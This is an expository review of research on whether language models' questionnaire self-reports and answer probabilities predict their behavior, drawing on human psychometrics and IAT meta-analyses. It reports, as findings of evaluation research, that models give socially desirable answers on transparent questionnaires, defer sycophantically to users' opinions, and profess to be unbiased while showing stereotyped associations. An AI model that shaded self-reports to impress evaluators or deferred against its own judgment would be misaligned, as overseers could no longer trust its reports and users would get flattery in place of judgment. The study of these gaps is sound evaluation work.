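The situations came from a dataset called Value Portrait, which contains 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby, each with five prepared responses. In an earlier study, 681 people had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how similar the responses were to their own thinking. A response was tagged with a value if people's scores on that value had a correlation of at least .30 with their ratings of the response. Responses were tagged with traits in the same way. For example, one response tagged for agreeableness is to a dispute about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

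Song and colleagues then calculated how probable each model found the tagged responses. Suppose that $n$ situations have at least one response tagged with a given value or trait, that the $i$-th of them has $m_i$ such responses, and that $\ell_{ik}$ is the log-probability of the $k$-th of these, added up over its tokens. The score for that value or trait is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i} \ell_{ik}$$

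Each $a_i$ is the average within one situation, and the score is the average of the $a_i$. If one situation has two benevolent responses with log-probabilities of −100 and −140, and another has a single one at −180, the situation averages are −120 and −180, and the score for benevolence is −150. A plain average of the three responses would be −140, because it would give the first situation twice the weight of the second.

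Ranking the ten values or the five traits by score gives what the researchers call a generation-probability profile. They compared this profile with the ranking from each questionnaire using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The long and short questionnaires agreed well, with an average correlation of .74 for values and .77 for traits. The generation-probability profile had correlations of only .31 and .28 with the two values questionnaires, and .26 and .11 with the two trait questionnaires.

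The correlations vary widely around these averages. On the short trait questionnaire, the correlation was .90 for Qwen2.5 72B and −.80 for Gemma 3 27B, though with only five traits to rank, a few changes in rank can change the coefficient a lot. The results show some sign of the pattern that Hu and Frank describe. On the long values questionnaire, the larger model in each of the four families had the higher agreement, but on traits this was true only of the two Qwen families.

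The formula also adds up log-probabilities without correcting for length, so a value whose tagged responses are long will rank low in every model. Benevolence came first in seven of the eight generation-probability profiles, which may reflect the prepared responses as much as the models. When Song and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, the average correlation with the long values questionnaire fell from .31 to −.04. The questionnaires and the response probabilities disagree with or without this correction, but the correction affects which values a model appears to favor.

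### Separating the question from the readout

In the appendix, the researchers gave four of the models the long values questionnaire again and recorded the probabilities of the numbered options instead of a written answer, so they could change one thing at a time. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Model | Readout changed: written answers and option probabilities | Question changed: option probabilities and response probabilities | Both changed: written answers and response probabilities |
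|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .74 | .47 | .45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | .13 | .10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .98 | .21 | .26 |
| Qwen3 30B | .54 | .55 | −.08 |
| Average | .79 | .34 | .18 |

In three of the four models, changing the readout had a much smaller effect than changing the question. For Gemma 3 27B, the written answers and the option probabilities gave almost the same ranking of the ten values, but neither was much like the ranking from the prepared responses. For Qwen3 30B, the two changes had about the same effect. Four models are too few to be conclusive, and the second round of the questionnaire used plainer prompts, so the first column also includes a small change of format. Still, most of the disagreement that Song and colleagues found seems to come from the change of question, and an evaluator could not have removed it by reading the questionnaire's logits.

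### Why a questionnaire can give away its purpose

Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the transparency of questionnaire items. An item about having a "forgiving nature" plainly concerns agreeableness. A model that identifies the trait can give similar answers to every item on agreeableness without any general tendency to behave that way. It may also choose answers that make a good impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding.

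To test recognition, the researchers showed seven of the models an item with the definition of a value or trait and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score was between .69 and .83 for the four questionnaires and .09 for the Value Portrait items. The questionnaire answers were also more consistent than the response probabilities. The trait that an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variation in answers to the long trait questionnaire, compared with about 9% for random grouping. Traits and values accounted for no more of the variation in the response probabilities than random groups did.

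For a stronger test, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires and kept the written readout. They replaced "is talkative", for instance, with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation that traits accounted for fell from 49% to 24%, and fell in all eight models. The share for values fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

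The new items were better questions, and they brought the stated answers closer to the response probabilities with no change of readout. The average agreement rose from .31 to .42 for values and from .26 to .46 for traits. Confusion should have lowered this agreement, so it probably doesn't explain why answers to the new items were less consistent, even though several items mention kitchens, road trips or a leaking pipe, which may be harder for a model to apply to itself.

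Training appears to strengthen the effect of transparency. The researchers compared base and tuned versions of four models on benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness. The tuned version scored higher on the questionnaires in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on scales of five or six points. When measured by response probabilities, the same three qualities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Tuning changed the response probabilities in similar ways across the four models, but the values that shifted were different from those that shifted on the questionnaires. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have concluded that training had made the models generally kinder.

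### How much the prepared responses can tell us

If the questionnaires and the prepared responses measured unrelated things even in people, their disagreement in models would mean little. Song and colleagues checked this with 24,320 ratings from 559 of the human participants. They tagged the responses using four-fifths of the people and tested the tags on the rest. People gave higher ratings to responses that matched their own questionnaire profile (p = .001), but the effect was small. The correlation was .06 for values and .03 for traits after adjusting for differences between responses and between raters. Single ratings are noisy, so we can't compare these figures directly with the models' .11 to .31, but they don't establish that human questionnaires predict such responses well. The participants were also only rating responses, which is different from acting on them.

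The study measures behavior by the probability a model assigns to responses that someone else prepared, not by what the model writes. A model may rank five prepared responses and then write something different. To see how plausible the prepared responses were, the researchers sampled ten replies from each model in each situation and ranked them together with the five prepared ones. For the GPT-OSS models, the best prepared response was usually the most probable of all 15. For both Gemma models, it typically came eleventh, behind all ten of the model's own replies. How those two models rank the prepared responses may therefore have little bearing on what they would write.

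Song and colleagues describe their measure as lying between a questionnaire and free generation. Their results are good evidence that a model's self-reports can differ from its response probabilities. But they didn't observe freely written replies or actions such as making a purchase, so the results don't show whether self-reports or probabilities would better predict those.

### The correspondence principle

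According to the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, broad questions predict behavior poorly because a measure predicts a behavior well only if the two match in action, target, context and time. They call this match correspondence.

LaPiere's letter and the scene at the hotel desk concerned the same action, accepting guests, but differed in target, context and time. Asking whether the clerk would give this couple a room tonight would have matched the scene more closely.

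Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior applies the principle to questionnaires. It treats a person's intention to perform a specific act as the immediate cause of the act. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the pressure they feel from others (the subjective norm), and how far they feel able to do it (perceived behavioral control). Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about .47 between people's intentions and behavior (22% shared variation), whereas correlations between broad traits and behavior rarely exceed .20 (4% shared variation).

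### Specific intentions in eleven models

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models. They used generated text throughout, so their study varies the question and leaves the readout alone. The 11 models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and each performed four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decided over 20 rounds how many of 32 cards to turn over, with more cards meaning more risk.
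- To test sycophancy, or deferring to others at the expense of one's own judgment, the model resolved a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again.
- To test honesty, the model answered factual questions, stated its confidence, and stated it again on review.
- To test implicit bias, the model took a text version of the IAT on six subjects of stereotyping.

Before the task, the model filled in either the Big Five Inventory or a questionnaire about the task. A Big Five item might ask whether the model is cautious, while the task questionnaire asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. Each task questionnaire had two versions describing contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The researchers repeated everything with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation),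 which gave about 54 observations per model and task across the two policies. They calculated the correlation within each model, then averaged across models.

They also ran each test in two ways. In one, the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation, so the model's earlier answers were in its context during the task. In the other, the task began in a new conversation. The second is closer to real use, since a deployed model does not normally have its answers to an evaluator's questionnaire in its context.

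| Task | Broad trait, same conversation | Specific self-report, same conversation | Specific self-report, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .07 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .06 | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 |

The specific self-report is the model's attitude in the honesty task and its intention in the other tasks. For the broad traits, the table shows whichever of the two that the researchers considered relevant predicted behavior better. A positive sign means the relation ran in the direction they expected.

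When a model answers the questions and performs the task in the same conversation, specific questions appear to predict its behavior far better than broad ones. Excluding implicit bias, the specific questionnaires had an average correlation of .40 with behavior, which is within the range found in people. Of 88 correlations for the Big Five, a broad questionnaire, only three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from what was expected.

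Much of the advantage disappeared when the conversations were separate. Across the four tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive relation, while Qwen3 235B's fell from .72 to −.14.

Filling in a questionnaire changed the sycophancy it was supposed to predict. In new conversations, the models gave way to the conflicting opinion 55% of the time. They did so 43% of the time after a questionnaire about deferring when uncertain, and never after one about exercising independent judgment. Even the Big Five Inventory, which has nothing to do with moral dilemmas, reduced the rate to 17%. In the card game, it raised the average number of cards from 8.9 to 13.2. An evaluator who tested for sycophancy right after a questionnaire could badly underestimate how often the model defers in ordinary use.

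### What survived separation

Honesty kept most of its correlation, at .53. For each model, half the observations come from one policy and half from the other. If the model endorses the first policy more than the second, and its behavior also fits the first one better, the observations form two clusters and the correlation is high, even if endorsement doesn't predict behavior within either cluster. The researchers' plots show such clusters for every task except the card game. The policy is also absent from the new conversation, so it can't affect the model's behavior there. The remaining correlation probably means that some models endorse the policy that matches what they usually do, which is a much coarser prediction than .53 suggests.

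Kocielnik and colleagues tried to remove this problem by comparing how much self-reports differed between the two policies with how much behavior differed under matching settings. In shared conversations, the correlation rose from .22 to .46 for the card game and fell from .47 to −.02 for sycophancy. They could not apply the check properly to honesty because its two policies, giving well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, aren't opposites.

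The strongest correlation to survive is the one for implicit bias, and it is negative. The researchers compare this to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation may be their scoring, which measured how well the behavior fitted the policy in the questionnaire, either to sort without bias or to sort quickly and intuitively. A model with equally stereotyped associations throughout would fit the intuitive policy well and the unbiased policy badly. If it also endorsed the unbiased policy more strongly, the correlation would be strongly negative even though its behavior never changed. The models' IAT scores were almost the same in shared and separate conversations, and the matched comparison, which used the raw bias scores, gave a correlation of only .16. The results support the claim that models profess to be unbiased but still show stereotyped associations.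 They are weak evidence that stronger intentions make the bias worse.

The comparison with the Big Five was also slightly uneven, because the trait questionnaire had no contrasting policies and so could not produce the two clusters that raised the other correlations. Kocielnik and colleagues accept this because specificity is the advantage they wanted to test. The trait scores also had little chance of predicting behavior, because changing the temperature or the seed varied them mostly at random. They were somewhat better at distinguishing models. For instance, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, but with 11 models and several traits to choose from, one such result could easily be a coincidence.

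Having the models play 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a retired Saudi businessman, made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make them better predictors of behavior. The correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38, and no model regained a relation it had lost. Song and colleagues found a similar split when they told models to answer as, for example, a person over 80 or someone on the political left. The questionnaire answers shifted in much the same direction as the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, but the shifts in response probabilities had no overall relation to those differences.

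## How far each measure agrees with itself

Noise may explain some of the weak correlations between questionnaires and behavior. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, for example, the variation in Big Five scores was mostly random. Psychologists have a formula for how much an unreliable measure weakens a correlation.

The formula assumes that each observed score is a true score plus a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Random errors leave the covariance between two measures unchanged but increase both standard deviations, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one:

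$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

Unreliable measures lower the observed correlation, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Suppose a model's preference has a true correlation of .5 with its behavior, the questionnaire has a reliability of .5, and the behavioral test has a reliability of .6. The observed correlation would be the true correlation times the square root of .5 × .6, which is about .55, so it would be about .27. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about .55.

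Attenuation can also distort a comparison of two readouts. If stated answers had a reliability of .9 and answer probabilities .4, and both captured the preference equally well, their correlations with the same behavior would be .37 and .24. An evaluator might conclude that the model's stated answers are closer to its real preferences, even though measuring the probabilities more carefully would remove the gap.

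### The same people on different days

In people, implicit measures are less stable over time than explicit ones. Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, followed people's self-concepts, racial attitudes and political attitudes in two studies. The average correlation between occasions was .54 for implicit measures and .75 for explicit ones. Within a session, the two kinds of measure had about equal agreement among their items. If we treat the correlations between occasions as reliabilities, an implicit measure's observed correlation with behavior would be about 15% lower than that of an explicit measure with the same true correlation.

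Part of the instability is noise within each session. *Implicit attitude measures* tested racial attitudes four times at two-week intervals and found that stability improved after correcting for disagreement among the items. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead Long Live the IAT*, largely accepts that the IAT's retest reliability is modest but objects to critics who compare the IAT with IQ tests or tests for depression.

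A person's score may change between tests because of measurement error or because the attitude itself has changed. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) tried to separate these explanations using six sets of race IAT results from 2,036 people, each tested twice. They used statistical models that divide a person's responses into several processes, including the ability to identify the correct key and the strength of each association. In one model, consistency between occasions was .52 for the ability to identify the correct key, .32 for the association of White with good, and .10 for the association of Black with bad. The associations, which are supposed to reflect the attitude, were therefore less stable than that ability.

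The researchers also simulated responses from known values and checked whether the models could recover those values. Recovery was good for sorting skill (.87) but mediocre for the associations (.59), so they could not tell whether the associations fluctuate or the test measures them badly. The interval between tests ranged from minutes to two years and made little difference to how consistent the associations were. If attitudes were changing slowly, consistency should have fallen over longer intervals, so this suggests noise or momentary fluctuation, although six datasets are few for such a comparison.

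### Unstable individuals and stable averages

Average IAT scores for places are much more stable than individual people's scores. The psychologists Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argue in *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) that implicit bias is therefore mostly a feature of situations. On their account, a test records which ideas come to mind easily at that moment, and biased ideas regularly come to mind more easily in some environments than in others.

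Their evidence includes an experiment on 18 college campuses, where nine treatments reduced implicit bias immediately but not by the follow-up test. In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) report that the correlation between the two tests was .72 for campus averages but only .25 for individual students, which casts doubt on the idea that the students had returned to their old attitudes. When they randomly reassigned students to campuses in the data, the correlation for averages fell to about the individual level, so the campuses must have differed in some way.

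Even a very small difference between campuses can produce a sizable correlation between group averages. Suppose campus accounts for 2% of the variation in students' scores, an invented figure. The scores of two students from the same campus would correlate at only .02. But if we averaged the scores of two separate groups of 100 students from each campus, the averages would correlate at .02/(.02 + .98/100), or .67, because averaging cancels out most individual differences.

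Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that this cancellation explains the whole pattern. In their view, implicit bias belongs to individuals and the tests measure it with a lot of error. When they simulated removing high scorers from high-bias campuses and low scorers from low-bias ones, the campus averages became less stable. Payne and colleagues reply that a high score may itself come from the environment. A student who walks past a Confederate monument every day would score higher on both tests, and removing that student would remove some of the campus's effect.

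Connor and Evers also found that IAT scores were slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays. The average scores for each day of the week had a retest correlation of .95, but the day accounted for .01% of the variation in individual scores, while a person's previous score accounted for 6%. They considered it absurd to conclude that bias is a property of weekdays. Payne and colleagues answer that the averages could still matter if discrimination were also more common on Sundays.

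Both sides accept the same statistics, so retest correlations alone can't settle what implicit bias is. But a stable average for a campus can help predict only what happens on that campus, and we can learn very little from it about a particular student. Likewise, a stable average over many prompts may be of little use for predicting what a language model will do with one of them.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

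*Test-retest reliability* means something different for a language model than for a person, because a model has no mood and, in separate conversations, no memory of its last answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes repeating the same prompt with the same settings, which tests repeatability, from asking an equivalent question in different words. Rewording the question comes closer to what psychologists need from a reliable measure, because real users won't repeat the evaluator's exact wording.

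Answer probabilities are highly repeatable. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, note that an identical prompt returns identical probabilities when the settings stay constant. In Thelwall and Yang's study, however, the probabilities from GPT-4o mini changed between runs. Written answers can change even at a temperature of 0. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) reports that 83.6% of 396 combinations of model, language and yes-or-no question gave the same answer in all three runs at that temperature. The share ranged from 71.7% to 98.0% depending on the model and language. Of the stable answers, 99.1% also stayed the same when "Yes or No" in the instructions was changed to "No or Yes". Those questions tested knowledge, however, and preferences are often more sensitive to presentation.

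### The same portfolio under two letters

Buchanan and Foster tested this sensitivity by offering models 170 pairs of identical portfolios, with one labeled A and the other B. A model with no position bias would give each letter half the probability. They also checked whether choices among three portfolios were transitive. If a model's choices are transitive and it prefers the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third, it also prefers the first to the third.

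Another test added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. Nobody should want it, so the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other should stay the same. If $D$ is the change in the log-odds, the score is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, which is 1 when the odds don't change. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Average share for the favored letter, identical portfolios | Transitive choices | Stability of odds after adding a worse option |
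|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | .994 | .920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | .986 | .327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 1.000 | .763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | .994 | .824 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 96% | .857 | .498 |
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 1.000 | .301 |
| Qwen 3 14B | over 99% | .983 | .322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99% | .968 | .122 |

Most models were nearly certain of their choice even when the options were identical. Gemma 4's score of .122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and a score of .920 to a change of about 17%. Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias also makes the odds less stable when more options are added. But across their 12 models, the two scores correlate at only about .24, and Gemma 2 9B had unstable odds despite little position bias.

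The models' rankings were much steadier. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and nearly all choices were transitive. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, and that this instability matters mainly when the options are close in value.

These good results come after a correction for position. The researchers showed each menu a second time with the portfolios swapped, and calculated

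$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

where $\Delta u$ is the log-odds of A over B in the original menu and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is the same quantity after the swap. Suppose a model favors the safer portfolio by 1 logit and favors whatever is labeled A by 3. With the safer portfolio as A, the log-odds are 4 and the model chooses it 98% of the time. After the swap, the log-odds of A are 2, and the model chooses the safer portfolio only 12% of the time. The formula gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the safer portfolio.

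However, a user who saw the menus in random order would get the safer portfolio 55% of the time, the average of 98% and 12%. The plain average is a better forecast of the model's choices than the corrected figure, although the corrected figure is a better estimate of what the model prefers apart from position. Both can be badly wrong for a user who sees only one order.

### Probabilities or log-odds

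The choice of scale can also affect whether a result looks reliable. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a user's contrary opinion changes a model's answer on each item, and checks whether the same items show large effects when the answer options are reversed. For the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B, the correlation between the effects in the two orders was −.01 when measured in probabilities and .71 when measured in log-odds.

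This can happen because a probability already near 0 or 1 can get only slightly closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 92% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both about 2.4 on the log-odds scale, but the first is 42 percentage points and the second is 9. If reversing the options moves an item's starting point from 50% to 90%, the same pressure on the model produces a much smaller effect in percentage points. Log-odds have the opposite drawback, since they treat a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% as a large change, though hardly any user would notice it. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing which one correlates better with behavior.

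### Do moral choices form a ranking?

Wasson and colleagues looked for consistent rankings in the moral choices of five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, all with reasoning switched off. They showed the models pairs of short descriptions, each violating a different one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, and asked which was morally worse. They used six sets of descriptions at different levels of severity and presented all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the first token, which together made up at least 98% of the probability on average.

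In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin flips on 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. Only eight sets fitted a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. The researchers also tested whether the model might be drawing at random from several rankings, and 13 sets passed.

Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is a strict test, since one pair moving from 51% to 49% can be enough to fail it, but some of the changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care moved from worst of the seven to second least bad. Position bias can even create a perfect ranking. If every pair lists the principles in the same sequence, a model that always chooses the first description will appear to rank them in that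 sequence, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking.

Averaging made the problem disappear from view. When the researchers averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

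| Comparison | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care worse than fairness | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Fairness worse than loyalty | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Care worse than loyalty | 40% | 80% | 60% |

The first order produces a cycle, and the reversed order produces the ranking care, loyalty, fairness. The averages give care, fairness, loyalty, a ranking that neither order produces.

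### Making an option better

A model with stable preferences should not become less likely to choose an option when the option improves. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each step more desirable than the last. An invented ladder about press freedom might run from newspapers that need a censor's approval to newspapers that print what they like. Models compared each step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times per pair, 10 in each order. This gave a curve for each ladder and comparison statement, showing how often the model chose each step.

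Across 16 model configurations, models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. But only 59.5% of the curves never fell, with individual configurations ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. A step's position on the ladder still helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. Failures were most common on religion and personal freedom.

The percentage of curves that never fall is an imperfect measure of coherence, because a flat curve also passes. A model that rejected all seven steps every time would pass without responding to the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58% showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

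The readout also affects the score. The base version of GLM-4.5, the only model the researchers scored by log-probability, had the lowest score, 10.1%. Probabilities show small dips that 20 choices at a temperature of 0 usually miss. A steadily rising or falling curve fitted this model's results about as well as it fitted those of the top scorers, so the low score may be due more to the readout than to the model's preferences.

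Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three sizes of GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in the hybrid version of GLM-4.5. Where reasoning makes choices more coherent, probabilities taken before the reasoning begins would not reflect the improvement.

### How steady are written answers?

Written answers also change with the wording of the question. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) asked each question from the World Values Survey in 6 to 20 ways, and found that capitalizing "God" or spelling "organization" with an *s* sometimes changed the distribution of answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores on the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire, in Spanish and English. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.125 points higher in Spanish.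 With paraphrased items, the difference was −0.031, so the apparent political shift between languages depended on the phrasing.

The order of the options sometimes matters little. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversing the response scale raised the average score by 0.03 on closed questions and lowered it by 0.03 on open ones. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. These are averages across models, so increases in some models could have cancelled decreases in others.

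Little direct evidence shows which readout is steadier for preference questions. *Look at the Text* found written answers more robust than first-token choices to changes in exam questions. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared token probabilities with the probabilities Llama 3.3 70B wrote out for 191 difficult science questions. The overall trends were similar, but the token probabilities varied more. Both results favor generated text, but both come from questions with correct answers.

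A fair comparison would also have to account for how coarse a single written answer is. If rewording a two-option question lowers the probability of A from 95% to 65%, greedy decoding still returns A, so the written answer doesn't register the change. But if the probability falls from 51% to 49%, the written answer flips even though the probability has barely changed. As with mismatch rates, the solution is to compare top answers with top answers, or distributions with distributions, across the same set of rewordings.

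### Averaging over question forms

A common remedy is to ask the question in several forms and average the results. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use a version of this called marginal action likelihood. If $Z$ is a set of equivalent ways to pose the same dilemma, the marginal action likelihood of an action $a$ is

$$\text{MAL}(a) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}P(a\mid z)$$

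They used three question forms and two orders of the actions, and sampled ten replies to each of the six versions. The measure therefore averages stated answers, although the same formula works with answer probabilities.

This let them separate the effect of the situation from the effect of the format. They took 302 moral dilemmas and added details that might change a person's judgment, such as making the person in danger a relative. These details made most of the 22 models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Each likelihood is an average over six versions of the question, so the shift is unlikely to come from the quirks of one prompt.

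Averaging also improves reliability. If the errors in different versions are independent, the average of $k$ versions, each with reliability $\rho$, has a reliability of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. Averaging six versions that each have a reliability of .5 would give a reliability of .86. In the example at the start, this would raise the observed correlation with behavior from .27 to .36. Averaging can't remove an error that all the versions share, such as a tendency to give the respectable answer however the evaluator asks.

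Averaging also hides disagreement between the versions. An average likelihood of 50% could mean that the model breaks the rule half the time in every version, or that it always does so in three versions and never in the other three. In the second case, an evaluator who knew which version resembled a user's prompt could predict the model's choice exactly, but not from the average alone. Reporting the result for each version alongside the average would preserve this information.

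### Reliable scores that predict nothing

Under the attenuation formula, low reliability limits how high an observed correlation can be, but even perfect reliability won't raise it if the true correlation is zero. In Contreras's study of 25 models, questionnaire scores had almost no relation to how the models wrote, even though the correlation between runs was at least .965 on every scale. Contreras notes that this shows how stable the same models' output is across repeated samples, which is different from retesting a person whose mood and memory have changed.

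Internal consistency is easy to raise by adding items. Sixty items with an average correlation of .10 have a combined consistency of .87, by the same formula that applies to averaging over question forms. The result is the same whatever the items have in common, and that may be only that their purpose is obvious, which is how Song and colleagues explained consistent questionnaire answers.

Position bias can be just as consistent. A model that always picks the first option will give the same answers in every run, and those answers will match its choices in any later task that lists the options in the same order. The attenuation formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Shared errors can make a correlation too high, so the behavioral test should vary the order of the options independently of the questionnaire, or list no options.

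## What implicit measures predict in people

A reliable measure is useful for forecasting only if it correlates with what someone later does. The first study of whether IAT scores predict behavior appeared in 2000, and hundreds more followed. Many also asked participants about their attitudes directly, so researchers have long made the kind of comparison that evaluators now want to make for language models. Psychologists call the behavior to be predicted the criterion.

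### Three meta-analyses

The first large meta-analysis on this subject, published by Greenwald and colleagues in 2009, combined 122 research reports with about 14,900 participants. The reports covered nine topics, including race, consumer choices, drug use and close relationships. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with the criteria, which included behavior, judgments and physiological measures. Self-reports had a higher average correlation, .361, but their correlations varied much more from study to study.

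The IAT predicted behavior between Black and White people better than self-reports did, with average correlations across studies of .236 and .117, respectively. This result mattered outside psychology because expert witnesses and judges were already citing IAT research as evidence that unconscious bias causes discrimination.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covers only race and ethnicity. It includes any correlation between an IAT and a criterion that "arguably measured some form of discrimination." The 308 correlations for the IAT averaged .14, and the 275 for self-reports averaged .12.

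Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, broadened the subject again to include gender, age, sexual orientation, religion and illness. They screened almost 4,000 reports and asked 183 authors for figures missing from their reports, which 134 supplied.

| Year and scope | Reports | Participants | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
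| 2009, nine topics | 122 | 14,900 | .27 | .36 |
| 2013, race and ethnicity | 46 | 5,433 | .14 | .12 |
| 2018, all social groups | 217 | 36,071 | .10 | .15 for attitudes, .08 for stereotypes |

A correlation of .27 means that two variables share about 7% of their variation, and a correlation of .10 means they share 1%. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it includes topics such as political and consumer preferences. For race and other group relations alone, the 2009 average was about .22, so the estimate for roughly the same subject has still fallen by about half.

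### Why the estimates differ

Most of the difference between the 2009 and 2013 results comes from which correlations the researchers counted. In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues included a correlation only if theory or the original researchers gave a reason to expect it. For example, one study used an IAT about race, athletics and academic work to predict judgments of a Black person's academic involvement. Greenwald and colleagues counted that correlation, but not the one between the same judgments and an IAT about general liking for Black and White people. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues counted both.

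*Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) compared the 2009 and 2013 datasets. The 100 correlations that appeared in the same form in both averaged .259. Another 52, which qualified only under the 2013 rule, averaged .025. Applying the 2009 rule to the 2013 data raised the overall average from .132 to .177. Under the same rule, the average for Black–White race alone was .204.

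The 2009 rule also has a weakness, because counting expected correlations will exaggerate how well the test predicts if some researchers form their expectations after seeing the data or write up only the results that fit. Thirty-three of the correlations in the 2013 data concerned behavior toward White people, and they averaged −.02. The original researchers had not reported 20 of these and had not expected the other 13 to show that the IAT predicts behavior. But Greenwald and colleagues concede that theory gives no strong reason for this lack of expectation, since a race IAT score depends as much on attitudes to White people as on attitudes to Black people. The lower figure is therefore the safer guide to what a score predicts.

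The two teams also averaged their results differently. The 2009 analysis averaged the correlations within each sample, and 44 of the 184 samples had three or more criteria. Oswald and colleagues kept the criteria separate and used a statistical method that allows for several results from the same people. They found that the IAT's average correlation with brain activity was .42, far higher than with any kind of behavior. They argue that brain scans had inflated the 2009 estimates, and that a difference in brain activity isn't discrimination unless it affects what someone does.

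Dividing samples into smaller groups lowered the estimates too. For one set of findings, the 2009 team had 14 correlations averaging .143, while the 2013 team had 38 averaging .070. If the older people in a sample are both more biased and more likely to discriminate, some of the correlation in the full sample comes from the difference between old and young, and that part disappears when researchers analyze the two groups separately.

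The 2009 team also made plain mistakes. In a supplement, Oswald and colleagues note that it filed a study of Germans interacting with German and Turkish partners under Black–White relations. Greenwald and colleagues reply that all such corrections together would matter little compared with the inclusion rules.

### Weak studies and badly matched questions

All three estimates depend on the quality of the original studies, which was often poor. The median sample in the 2018 meta-analysis was 40 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is at least .43. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of .10, a study would need 782 people. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies "should never have been undertaken." They add that researchers had put far more effort into checking the reliability of their attitude measures than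 of their behavior measures.

Better-designed studies produced higher correlations. Kurdi and colleagues identified 13 studies that were designed to test prediction, used a standard IAT or a close relative with attributes that were true opposites, compared behavior toward two groups, and closely matched the test to the behavior. The average correlation in these studies was .37. As they relaxed the requirements, it fell to .23, then .13, and then .10 for the full set.

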